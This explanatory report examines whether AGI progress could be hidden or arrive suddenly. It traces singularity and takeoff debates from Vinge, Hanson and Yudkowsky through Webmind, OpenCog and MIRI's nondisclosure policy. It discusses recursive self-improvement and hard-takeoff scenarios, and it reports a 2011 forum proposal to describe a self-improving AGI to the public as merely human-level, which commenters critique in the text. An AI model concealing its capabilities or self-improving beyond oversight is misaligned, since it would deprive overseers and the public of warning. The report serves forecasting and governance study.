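# How AGI developers report their progress, and whether a breakthrough could arrive without warning

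## What does it mean to say that AGI progress is slow, concealed or sudden?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies and research groups have said they intend to build one. When such a group says little for years, outsiders have to interpret the silence. The group may be stuck, it may be keeping an advance secret, or it may be close to a breakthrough that will surprise everyone, including its own staff.

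The question matters in December 2026 because leading companies say they have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts the progress of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and includes three models that the company has not released. The newest is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, according to a report in the Chinese technology press, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published two weeks before Kaplan's paper, gives a similar record for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and includes one unreleased model.

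### The terms

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets a stricter test, under which AI must be able to replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that required machines to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the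 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. One that equals the median skilled adult at most tasks, but costs more to run than that adult's salary, is Competent on the DeepMind ladder and fails the 95% test. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" doesn't refer to a definite property, because nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the scores, or what resources the humans and the AI may use. A secretive developer can therefore deny in good faith that it has AGI while holding a system that meets someone else's definition, so a dated score on a named test is more informative than a yes or no about whether it has AGI.

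The technological singularity is the hypothesised point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People now use the word more loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* applies it to the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development, and several company heads say the singularity in that sense has already begun. "Singularity surprise" is a convenient label for a singularity that arrives with little public warning.

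The underlying reasoning is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine able to far surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

The terms "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement" describe how this might happen. In the email *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the first term and defined it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* adds that the program probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting, without human help. Recursive self-improvement is the wider idea that AI systems do the work that improves the next AI systems, whether or not any program edits itself.

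People who argue about self-improvement often mean different kinds of it. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no, partly because a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay frozen while the model runs. That is an argument against a seed AI of the kind Yudkowsky described, but not against a succession of models that each help design and train the next. The article acknowledges that models help improve parts of their own systems, but argues that people still start every such cycle. Axios likewise reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for a loop that needs minimal human guidance, and reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached it.

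Such a loop speeds up if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of improving AI, and slows down if it grows more slowly. Improvements get harder because researchers find the easy ones first. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the research labour available. If each doubling of efficiency then takes *k* times as much work as the one before, it takes *k*/2 times as long. With *k* at 1.5, a first doubling that takes twelve months is followed by one that takes nine and then one that takes just under seven. With *k* at 3, the doublings take twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers acceleration more likely, but it identifies two constraints that this calculation leaves out: limited computing power for experiments,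 and the months that a new training run can take.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Writers call it "hard" if it takes hours to months and "soft" if it takes years or longer. *What about the Singularity?* (Kuipers, 2006) describes an extreme scenario for a hard takeoff. A laboratory completes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, and the staff leave to celebrate without shutting the computers down. If the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, it will have had more than 8,200 years of subjective time by noon on Monday. Kuipers thought it more likely that the machine would have gone mad from boredom, and so did not worry much about the scenario.

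A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. A broader definition, covering any use a developer makes of a model for its own work, is more useful because a company can sell a model and still use it for its own research. The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use.

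### Two questions inside three words

"Slow" describes the technology's progress, while "concealed" describes what the developer tells other people. "Sudden" can describe either, since an abrupt advance and an abrupt announcement look much alike from outside. It therefore helps to consider how capability changes separately from when outsiders hear about it.

Capability may stall, rise steadily or rise abruptly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of an abrupt jump, or discontinuity, as the number of years of progress at the previous rate that would have produced the same improvement. In its example, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. The measure requires a judgement about how the old trend would have continued. It also distinguishes a jump from an acceleration, in which progress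 becomes faster but still passes through every intermediate level.

The table crosses the two questions. All nine cases are imaginary.

| Capability inside the developer | Outsiders hear promptly | Outsiders hear late | Outsiders never hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stalled** | A lab publishes flat results every year and admits that its main idea has failed. | A start-up reveals in its sixth year that its design stopped improving in its second. | A project promises a thinking machine, runs out of ideas and lets its website lapse. |
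| **Steady** | A company releases each model, with its scores, within weeks of finishing it. | A company uses each model privately for a year before it sells it. | A government laboratory improves a classified system every year and publishes nothing. |
| **Abrupt** | A team gains five years' progress from one new training method and publishes it that week. | A team makes the same discovery and builds on it for a year before it tells anyone. | A trading firm makes the same discovery and simply collects the profits. |

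The failed project, the classified laboratory and the trading firm all look the same to an outsider, as the last column shows. Silence is evidence of failure only to the extent that failing groups go quiet more often than succeeding ones. In an invented example, nine in ten projects prone to silence are stuck and one is advancing. If 80% of stuck projects fall silent and only 40% of advancing ones do, an outsider who meets a silent project should lower the chance that it is advancing from 10% to about 5%. If the two percentages are swapped, because a group with something valuable has more reason to hide it, the chance rises to about 18%. If both kinds fall silent equally often, the outsider learns nothing from silence. Anyone who argues from silence relies on figures like these, usually without stating them, and so needs a view about why developers speak or keep quiet.

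Delay can also distort the apparent speed of progress. Suppose a company's best internal model gains one point a month on some test, and the company releases each model a year after finishing it. The public record also rises one point a month, but stays twelve points behind. If the company then stops releasing models for six months, outsiders see a flat line and some conclude that progress has stalled. At the end of the six months, the company releases its newest model, and the public record rises eighteen points in a day. The old trend would have added six points over those months, so the excess is twelve points, or one year of progress by AI Impacts' measure. Progress inside the company was steady throughout. If *t* is the internal level and *d* the delay in months, the public level is *t* − *d*, so a change in *d* alone can create an apparent stall or jump.

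### Three ways to be surprised

An advance can surprise outsiders because it was sudden for everyone, including its developers. In Kuipers' story, the laboratory's staff do not know on Friday afternoon what they will find on Monday, so they have nothing to conceal. Even if the laboratory had been completely open, the public would have had no more than a few hours' notice. A rule requiring it to disclose its results would not have helped, because it had no such result to disclose on Friday.

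A gradual advance can also surprise outsiders if the developer hid it. Insiders watched it happen, perhaps for years, and could have warned others. Disclosure rules can help most in this case. Outsiders are also most likely to mistake this kind of advance for an abrupt one because, as with the eighteen-point leap, they see several years of ordinary progress all at once.

The remaining possibility is that the advance was public and people ignored it. Surprises can occur even in the table's "promptly" column, because a developer can publish a result that few people read, that most readers dismiss as exaggeration, or whose importance only a specialist could see. People would then need better ways to interpret what they already had, and more disclosure of the same kind would not help much.

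Real cases can combine these. A company might make a sudden discovery, conceal it for eight months, and then announce it, and the public might take another year to believe it.

The three most useful dates for separating the causes would be when the capability first existed inside the developer, when the developer disclosed it, and when people outside began to take it seriously. In the mixed case just described, the eight months between existence and disclosure measure the concealment, and the year between disclosure and belief measures the neglect. Neither interval shows whether the discovery was abrupt. Judging that requires the developer's results on a consistent test from before the first date, and any forecasts its staff wrote down at the time. If the scores jumped and the forecasts missed the jump, the insiders were surprised too.

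The evidence for the three dates comes from different sources. Publications and public forecasts are dated, so outsiders can check whether people overlooked something that was already public. The date of first internal use is usually recorded in the developer's files. Outsiders learn it through a voluntary release, a leak, a legally required report, or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company).

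A smooth series on one internal measure is weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened. Pachocki's record tracks perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to that record, one on each side of a turning point. A difference in slope would show a change of speed, while a break between the lines would show a jump. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. An advance that came entirely from that stage would not appear in the record, however large it was.

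Disclosure can also be partial, which the table's three columns don't show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR's assessors examined confidential material on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and promptly published their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders could therefore learn what the assessors believed, but could not use the missing evidence to check whether progress had been steady or abrupt.

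## Did the early singularity writers expect any warning?

Most of the early writers expected signs that the singularity was getting closer, but they disagreed about whether anyone would recognise the last step before it happened. Vinge expected years of visible symptoms, followed by an event whose date nobody had predicted.

### Vinge's symptoms and Vinge's surprise

Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying it would be a surprise if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge expected that the trigger would "likely be unexpected -- perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters".

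Two arguments in the essay support that guess. First, people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them on animals, and Vinge expected machines to make a comparable leap beyond people. If such machines then designed better ones, the change would probably be faster than every earlier technical revolution, leaving little time between the first sign of success and its consequences. Second, Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so he thought computers would become substantially more powerful than the brain before anyone found a program that worked. Researchers would then fail repeatedly on hardware that was already good enough, and the first success might differ from the last failure by only a small adjustment.

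Vinge's surprise scenario depends on the earlier models being useless. Developers in 2026 have a long series of partly capable models to test, so they could hardly say that all the previous ones were catatonic. That makes his scenario less likely, but a large step between one model and the next is still possible.

Some of the essay's other routes would give people even less to notice. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, and all our devices would then seem to come alive at once. Vinge also argued that better interfaces and networks were already amplifying human intelligence, and that most of the people who built them didn't see their work that way.

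Vinge predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event approached, and that it "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown". The phrase "Singularity surprise" has no known author, but this sentence expresses the idea. Familiarity wouldn't help much, because people could expect the singularity without knowing what would follow it. Science-fiction writers had been the first to face this problem. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to a world, in the near future, run by minds they couldn't imagine.

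Vinge described symptoms that anyone could observe. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite had truly productive jobs and lasting technological unemployment set in. People in other creative fields would have the same difficulty as the science-fiction writers. Radical ideas would also spread faster. Vinge thought they already reached the general culture in about eighteen months, down from decades, but allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

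Some signs would also show that the singularity was not coming. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. If they were right, the computers of 1993 were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. Signal processing might become superb, but no machine would ever become conscious.

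Each of these signs could be present for years before the event, so none of them shows whether it is a year or a decade away. Someone who saw every symptom on the list could conclude that Vinge's forecast was on course, but could not tell whether a particular laboratory was close.

### The 2005 talk

Twelve years later, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) compared soft and hard takeoffs. He said people may not agree on when a soft takeoff began or ended, while a hard one takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". He likened the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might well be impossible to plan for rationally.

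The talk gives three stories of how a hard takeoff might start: as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup (perhaps an inadvertent one), or as the climax of a military arms race. Each gets only a line, but they differ in who could have warned the public. The experimenters have nothing to report, like the laboratory staff in Kuipers' story. The company with the marketing coup wants people to hear about its product but may not understand what the product will do. Secrecy is essential to the surprise only in the arms race, where the governments know exactly what they are attempting and have strong reasons to hide it. Vinge had described such a race in 1998. Two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence wins for good, spy on each other with better and better technology until the contest shrinks to a few final hours in which both take very big chances.

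Vinge also revised the signs of failure. Perhaps the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in computers adds the same fixed amount to what programs can do. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in software. The symptoms would be large software projects that fail, hardware demand that falls behind Moore's law (the regular doubling of components on a chip), and software too weak to support radically new hardware.

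Vinge thought that a soft takeoff would be far safer, and that the best way to try for one was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the singularity. Amplification might not slow the transition, but it could let people keep up with events as the singularity approached, and the internet would let very large numbers of them watch and advise. Nobody could ban secret military research of this kind, so Vinge wanted to encourage public research alongside it.

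Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people are shaped by millions of years of violent evolution, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge agreed that this was a real danger, but answered that spreading the benefits widely would reduce it. Amplifying human intelligence would also do little about a hard takeoff that began elsewhere, since 100 hours is a short time even for well-equipped observers.

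### The 1998 exchange

Between those two texts, the economist Robin Hanson organised a critical discussion of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment in up to 1,500 words, and 13 did so (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Two weeks of open debate followed that September on the email list of the Extropians, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

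*Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) contains the thirteen responses. Hanson's own response argued against the runaway. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer who redesigns its own mind to be 1% smarter, then does it again, with the task equally hard each time. If the first improvement takes a month, the next takes 1% less time, and so on, and the times add up to 101 months, when the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite. The engineer takes more than four years to become twice as smart and about seven and a half to become ten times as smart. It becomes a hundred times as smart nine months after that, and a thousand times as smart within another month. Even in this runaway, anyone who can measure the engineer's progress has years of warning, although most of the change comes at the very end.

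Hanson argued that each improvement in intelligence is harder than the last, because people make the easiest ones first. If each step were just 1% harder, the added difficulty would cancel out the added intelligence. Every step would then take a month, and intelligence would double about every six years indefinitely. As evidence, Hanson noted that average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because their design problems had become harder too. He argued that a single improvement in intelligence would produce a single jump in world output but would not by itself raise the growth rate. Growth might well speed up as the world economy expanded, but that process had been running for millennia, so economists could expect the existing trend to continue.

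The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that human-level machines would not quickly produce superhuman ones, since the world already contained plenty of human-level minds and cognitive scientists had not managed to make themselves smarter. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would need money, experiments, and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible. On this view, a laboratory might surprise everyone with a breakthrough, but the world would still have years to respond.

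Other contributors gave different reasons to expect a gradual approach. Anders Sandberg argued that there would be earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes before anyone developed superintelligence. He added that a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead in everything, because it would lack specialists in many of the fields it needed. Alexander Chislenko no longer expected any single point of transition, and distrusted the indicators people were watching. Forecasters had moved from population to energy use, then to space travel, and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that a small part of humanity might take off while the majority barely noticed.

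Yudkowsky disagreed with nearly all of this, and "wouldn't be surprised if tomorrow was the Final Dawn". He divided the singularity into two stages. In the slower one, which could last a generation, the first enhanced minds disrupt history as progress accelerates, wealth fluctuates and societies break down. In the second, a seed AI that can start out far less intelligent than a person rewrites itself, and the whole process can take a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky hoped to go straight to the second stage to avoid the dangers of the first. But outsiders could observe only the first stage in time, so skipping it would also remove the warning.

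During the open debate, Vinge agreed to rank the possibilities as bets. He put a very hard takeoff, which would give almost no warning, first. Second was no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson tried to find out why Vinge ranked them this way. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that the future would not be literally unknowable, and that the central issue was now timing. Nine days later Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of the definition of the singularity and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. The most influential forecast of a surprise therefore rested largely on intuition. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of sudden jumps in a longer debate ten years later.

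### What Yudkowsky planned to tell people

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out a programme for building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology (machines built to molecular precision). Yudkowsky announced the plan on 1 January 2000 and gave its web address so that anyone could read it. Vinge and Hanson had written as observers, but Yudkowsky expected to be an insider and so had to decide how much to tell outsiders.

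The plan's publicity was meant to find helpers without making opponents. On the easiest path, wealthy people in Silicon Valley would support the project, politicians would leave it alone, and the owners of supercomputers would either believe in it or look away when the time came to run the final program. Yudkowsky also hoped to find "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He doubted this was achievable, because it would work only if nobody outside a technically minded minority heard of the idea and believed it, and he thought someone else would spread the idea if the project didn't.

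Yudkowsky therefore proposed different documents for different readers. Articles for the general public would lead curious readers to introductory web pages, which would lead to the full technical account. The first layer, for readers new to the subject, was to mention AI and the difficulty of predicting an enhanced intelligence, but not the positive feedback that would keep the intelligence growing. A reader who stopped there would have missed the main reason to expect anything sudden. In *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed the advice into mock commandments. One was to convey enough future shock for the audience to feel it, but not enough to send people "screaming into the night".

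The plan let writers leave material out of the introduction, but it set a limit: "One mustn't lie to the reader." Writers should not assert anything they didn't personally believe, and someone who went on to the complete account should not feel that the introduction had deceived them. The omitted material was a few links away.

The wider public would hear about the singularity only when that became necessary, or when the project had the resources to win a public argument. Yudkowsky thought that if the project could finish without the singularity ever becoming a matter of public policy, "maybe we should". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) predicted that if the event happened in public and lasted longer than milliseconds, "It'll be a madhouse".

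The plan also included preparations for regulation, including rules that might require public disclosure. The project should keep copies of its work in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or even China, and consider that its programmers might have to contribute anonymously. The engineers who understood the final program would make the decisions about it. Yudkowsky feared that a board of directors might lose its nerve at the last moment, and he did not want voters or a government to decide either. He did want the organisation to publish its accounts and salaries, partly so that the engineers could leave and start again elsewhere if the board interfered. He later disowned his views from this period.

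### Open or secret development

The original plan relied on open-source software, which anyone can read and improve. Yudkowsky argued that each new idea attracts more programmers to an open project, while a closed project must develop every idea with its own resources. By the time he and others had founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he had changed his mind. A note added to the plan assigned the seed AI to a private research team because it might need fewer resources than he had thought. Open development remained the fallback if the problem proved harder.

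The institute was open about its aim. In *Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000), Yudkowsky answered a question about its focus with "We're here to build the superintelligence." But it kept the detailed design private, which drew criticism. By April 2001, members of SL4, a mailing list named after the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of future shock, had been discussing an open-source seed AI and how the institute should handle the media, according to Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*. The same post quotes an appeal to Yudkowsky from Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems. Tymes argued that one person working alone never finishes such a project. He said that publishing notes lets other people fill the gaps and forces the writer to find out whether the ideas are as well organised as they seem. He saw at most a few per cent chance that openness would decide between a friendly AI by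 2010 and an unfriendly one after 2030.

This was close to the case Yudkowsky had made a year earlier, and it didn't change the policy. The note about a private team was still in the plan when he last modified it, six days after the post. Both sides were arguing about the quickest way to finish, and neither treated warning the public as a reason to publish. Neither considered that publicity could create competitors. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* repeats an account in which Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

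A later dispute on the forum LessWrong addressed public opposition directly. *Self-improving AGI* (2011) proposed a "semi-covert international effort", modelled loosely on the physics laboratory CERN. Its anonymous author, who had a background in psychology, saw no harm in talking freely while most people still considered AGI science fiction, but expected to reconsider in perhaps a decade. The author argued that the public would never consent to a self-improving machine, so the builders should tell people it was roughly as intelligent as a human and leave out the self-improvement. This went further than Yudkowsky's plan, which had allowed omissions but no lies.

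One commenter replied that secrecy makes the machine itself more dangerous. Almost all programs contain mistakes, and more readers find more of them, which is why cryptographers distrust any system whose design is unpublished. Secret teams also don't share warnings, so if three teams each discover a different way that a design can seem safe when it isn't, each may still be fooled by the other two. Finally, the commenter argued that once people suspect a project of lying about its purpose, they have little reason to believe anything else it tells them, and that the essay itself had now given them grounds for suspicion.

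*Self-improving AGI* accepted the first two points and added that a leak would cause a fatal public backlash. It answered that an international project would bring in more experts and make each country's public less suspicious. More experts would help with errors only if they could see the code. The larger project wouldn't help with trust, because the plan still requires a false description of the machine, and more people would be in a position to correct that description.

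Another commenter of the period raised the danger of war, suggesting that many reasonable people might treat a secret, unilateral decision to start a takeoff as grounds for attack. The commenter asked what an Israeli prime minister should do on learning that an Iranian AI project would probably take off within two months. Someone replied that this was silly, since opponents of technology have never had much power and are rarely warlike. The reply misses the point, because the attacker in the example is a rival state with an army. *Self-improving AGI* had used the same fear to argue for an international project, saying that countries left out of a national one would not tolerate it. An international project removes the motive to attack only for the countries that join, and each new member adds people who have to keep the secret.

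## Were the quiet AGI projects of the 2000s and 2010s hiding progress?

The Singularity Institute was one of a handful of small groups that set out to build AGI around 2000. Most told outsiders more about their aims than about their results. Some have since released code, explained why they closed, or reported how their private research went, and none of these records describes a hidden AGI. The groups kept things from outsiders, but one of them was mainly hiding money troubles.

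### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics and computer science, started Webmind Inc. with five co-founders and a few months' funding in early 1998. Goertzel (2001) recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that they aimed to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. Until it was ready, they planned to earn money by using parts of it to predict financial markets.

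The company was open about this. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about it, wealthy readers invested. One early backer told potential investors that if the machine failed, they could at least say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle".

Webmind's design treated a mind as a large population of small programs that recognise patterns in one another. By 1999 the modules for reasoning, language and learning were starting to work together, and the staff thought they were nearly finished. Then the code became too complex to manage, and they rewrote its core from scratch. In late 2000 they again thought they were nearly finished, with almost all the code written and only the teaching left. Version 0.5, finished in early 2001, was the first to run all the modules together. It was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and the staff couldn't tune its hundreds of interacting settings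 because each experiment took so long. Goertzel still called it a "¾ finished thinking machine".

Anyone who leaked the Webmind staff's opinion in 1999 or 2000 would have sincerely reported that AGI was close. Insiders know more than outsiders about what they have built, but the Webmind staff were predicting how their system would behave before they had ever run it as a whole.

Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, after two groups of investors had pulled out. The company announced that it had scheduled the AI's completion for mid-2002. In *Webmind*, an account of the design, Goertzel (2001) promised a first version within 9 to 24 months if the remaining team found funding. It would hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, though it would be much less intelligent than people overall. A couple of years later it would be able to rewrite its own source code, and Goertzel expected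 it to then need years rather than hours to reach superhuman intelligence.

Webmind withheld little about its design. *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, described it at book length, and Goertzel put the manuscript online. Managers were less open about money. Investment sometimes reached the bank only a couple of hours before payroll went out, and employees never realised how close the company was to failing. The Brazilian office, which at one point had 60 of the 130 staff, learned of the closure from a short email on its last day.

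Webmind was so short of money that it could hardly have afforded to hide a working AGI. Goertzel thought that a program able to converse like a person by early 1999 would have made the business a success, or at least let the founders sell it for a good price. The software Webmind had for sale classified documents and predicted markets, and used only pieces of the larger system. By June, according to Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001), about a dozen former employees planned to analyse gene and protein data instead.

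Goertzel continued the AGI work at another company, Novamente. In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project based on Novamente's code (Goertzel 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*). Novamente may have kept some code back, but outsiders could now read and run the code OpenCog was building on.

OpenCog's 2011 timeline laid out a series of developmental stages ending in full human-level AGI in 2019–2021. The project produced chatbots and characters for virtual worlds, and experimented with robots. However, its vision and learning programs never ran on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems, and its language program relied on brittle hand-written rules. The developers had planned to combine the components through a shared store of knowledge, but never managed to. By 2019, investors and programmers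 had lost interest.

### Can anyone measure half an AGI?

Two years into OpenCog's development, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) offered a reason why such a project might have little to show. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, they observed that researchers could name sensible tests for a finished AGI, such as getting through university on the same terms as a human student, but had no agreed test for a system that was halfway there. Suggestions included making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story and learning an arbitrary video game. For each task, some researchers thought that only something close to AGI could do it, while others expected a special-purpose program to manage it.

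The proposed explanation is that the parts of a mind work well only in combination, which Goertzel and Wigmore called cognitive synergy. Suppose an AGI needs ten components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. They also made a stronger assumption, that for any single task someone can write a program that is much simpler than the six-component system and performs better. This is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others must be more flexible than one built for a single job, and so takes more work, as they had found in OpenCog.

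If both assumptions hold, narrow programs will score highest on every intermediate test, and a nearly complete AGI may look no better than a poor one. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They added that they would love to have a good test, partly to convince sceptics and funders.

The argument supports Vinge's guess that the first success might follow a series of useless models. A year earlier, Goertzel had expected the path to a machine capable of a hard takeoff to be "somewhat gradual, not extremely sudden". Both can be true if developers add components gradually but the system's abilities appear only at the end. Outsiders who judge progress by those abilities would still be surprised.

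But the same observation fits a project that will never work. Two projects might each have eight of their ten planned components and perform badly. The first needs only the missing two, while the second has a mistaken design and would perform just as badly with all ten. A funder couldn't use the argument to tell them apart. The argument would have excused Webmind's disappointing results in 1999 as easily as those in 2001. Goertzel and Wigmore claimed only that poor results may not mean a project is on the wrong path, which is reasonable. To show that a project is on the right path, its developers need an intermediate result that could have turned out badly.

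If the components reinforce one another, as the developers' own theory holds, improving them should have a growing effect on the whole, and the developers could check for this. In a made-up example, a system has ten components, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its score is all ten multiplied together. When every component is at 0.6, the system scores 0.6%. At 0.7 it scores about 3%, at 0.8 about 11% and at 0.9 about 35%. A narrow program might beat all these scores, but the developers would see their own score more than triple at each step. If the design were mistaken, the score would stay low even as the components improved. The developers could also remove one component at a time. If the rest worked just as well without it, that would count against the claim that the system needs them all.

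Readers suggested other signs in the comments. Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had learned its skills, so a coffee-making robot would count only if it had a history of acquiring the abilities involved. Goertzel replied that a programmer could fake such a history by building in the finished skill and having the machine reveal it in stages. Russell Wallace proposed testing many different tasks together, since the goal was generality. Goertzel answered that the top-ranked system would depend on how the tasks were weighted.

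Another reader, Josh Jordan, suggested the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text. Goertzel thought people could make small gains by adjusting existing compressors, but that large gains would be extremely hard and there might be nothing feasible in between. That objection now looks weak. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and OpenAI's perplexity record measures how well a model predicts text. Language models have improved on that measure in many intermediate steps, so partial progress is measurable for at least one kind of system, which the theory of synergy gave no reason to expect.

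### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

Around 2003 the Singularity Institute turned from building a seed AI to the problem of making one safe. In 2007 it announced a practical project to have MOSES, a program that learns by simulating evolution, improve its own method of learning. The institute sought money to hire two researchers, one for this project and one for theory.

Goertzel wrote that by 2010 the institute's researchers were not trying to do any practical AGI work. He had held the title of director of research there but had directed only OpenCog, which the institute no longer considered part of its focus. Many of the institute's staff and supporters had good reason not to build an advanced AGI, because they believed that anyone who built one without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

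Outsiders found it hard to tell what the institute was doing instead. When the institute was ten years old, a sceptical LessWrong reader asked whether anything had come of the 2007 plan, and why there was no timeline or progress report. The reader could identify only one staff member who had done actual AI-related work, and was reluctant to donate without knowing what the money would pay for. One reply promised exciting news but gave no details. Another said that the institute did more than it reported and was bad at tracking its own progress. A researcher thinking of joining would have had the same difficulty.

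The institute was also reluctant to publish work that might help someone build AGI, even when the connection was remote. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) quotes board member Anna Salamon recalling that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was safe to release. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It involved no practical engineering, yet the institute took almost six months to decide whether to publish it.

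By 2018 the institute was called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares was its executive director. That November, he announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered a programme begun in 2017 to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems that people could understand and direct.

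Soares argued that researchers can't predict which ideas about safety will also make AI more powerful. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes results more reliable without making computers faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing machine learning programs that can. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own results would resemble, and finding out might take years.

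The researchers had also noticed that they avoided some lines of thought when they expected to publish. In closed sessions they could have an idea first and worry about its dangers later. Soares thought outsiders would miss little in the meantime, because the ideas were still too confused to be useful to them.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, and listed the difficulty of attracting and evaluating new researchers first. He also expected MIRI to get less feedback and donors to find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) nevertheless reported that recruitment was going well. MIRI had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. This is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, because most of 2018 had passed before MIRI announced the policy.

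The research did less well. In 2018, Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected it to die soon. A year later, MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported Soares's view that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, a few tried to rescue the research, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute was scaling the research back.

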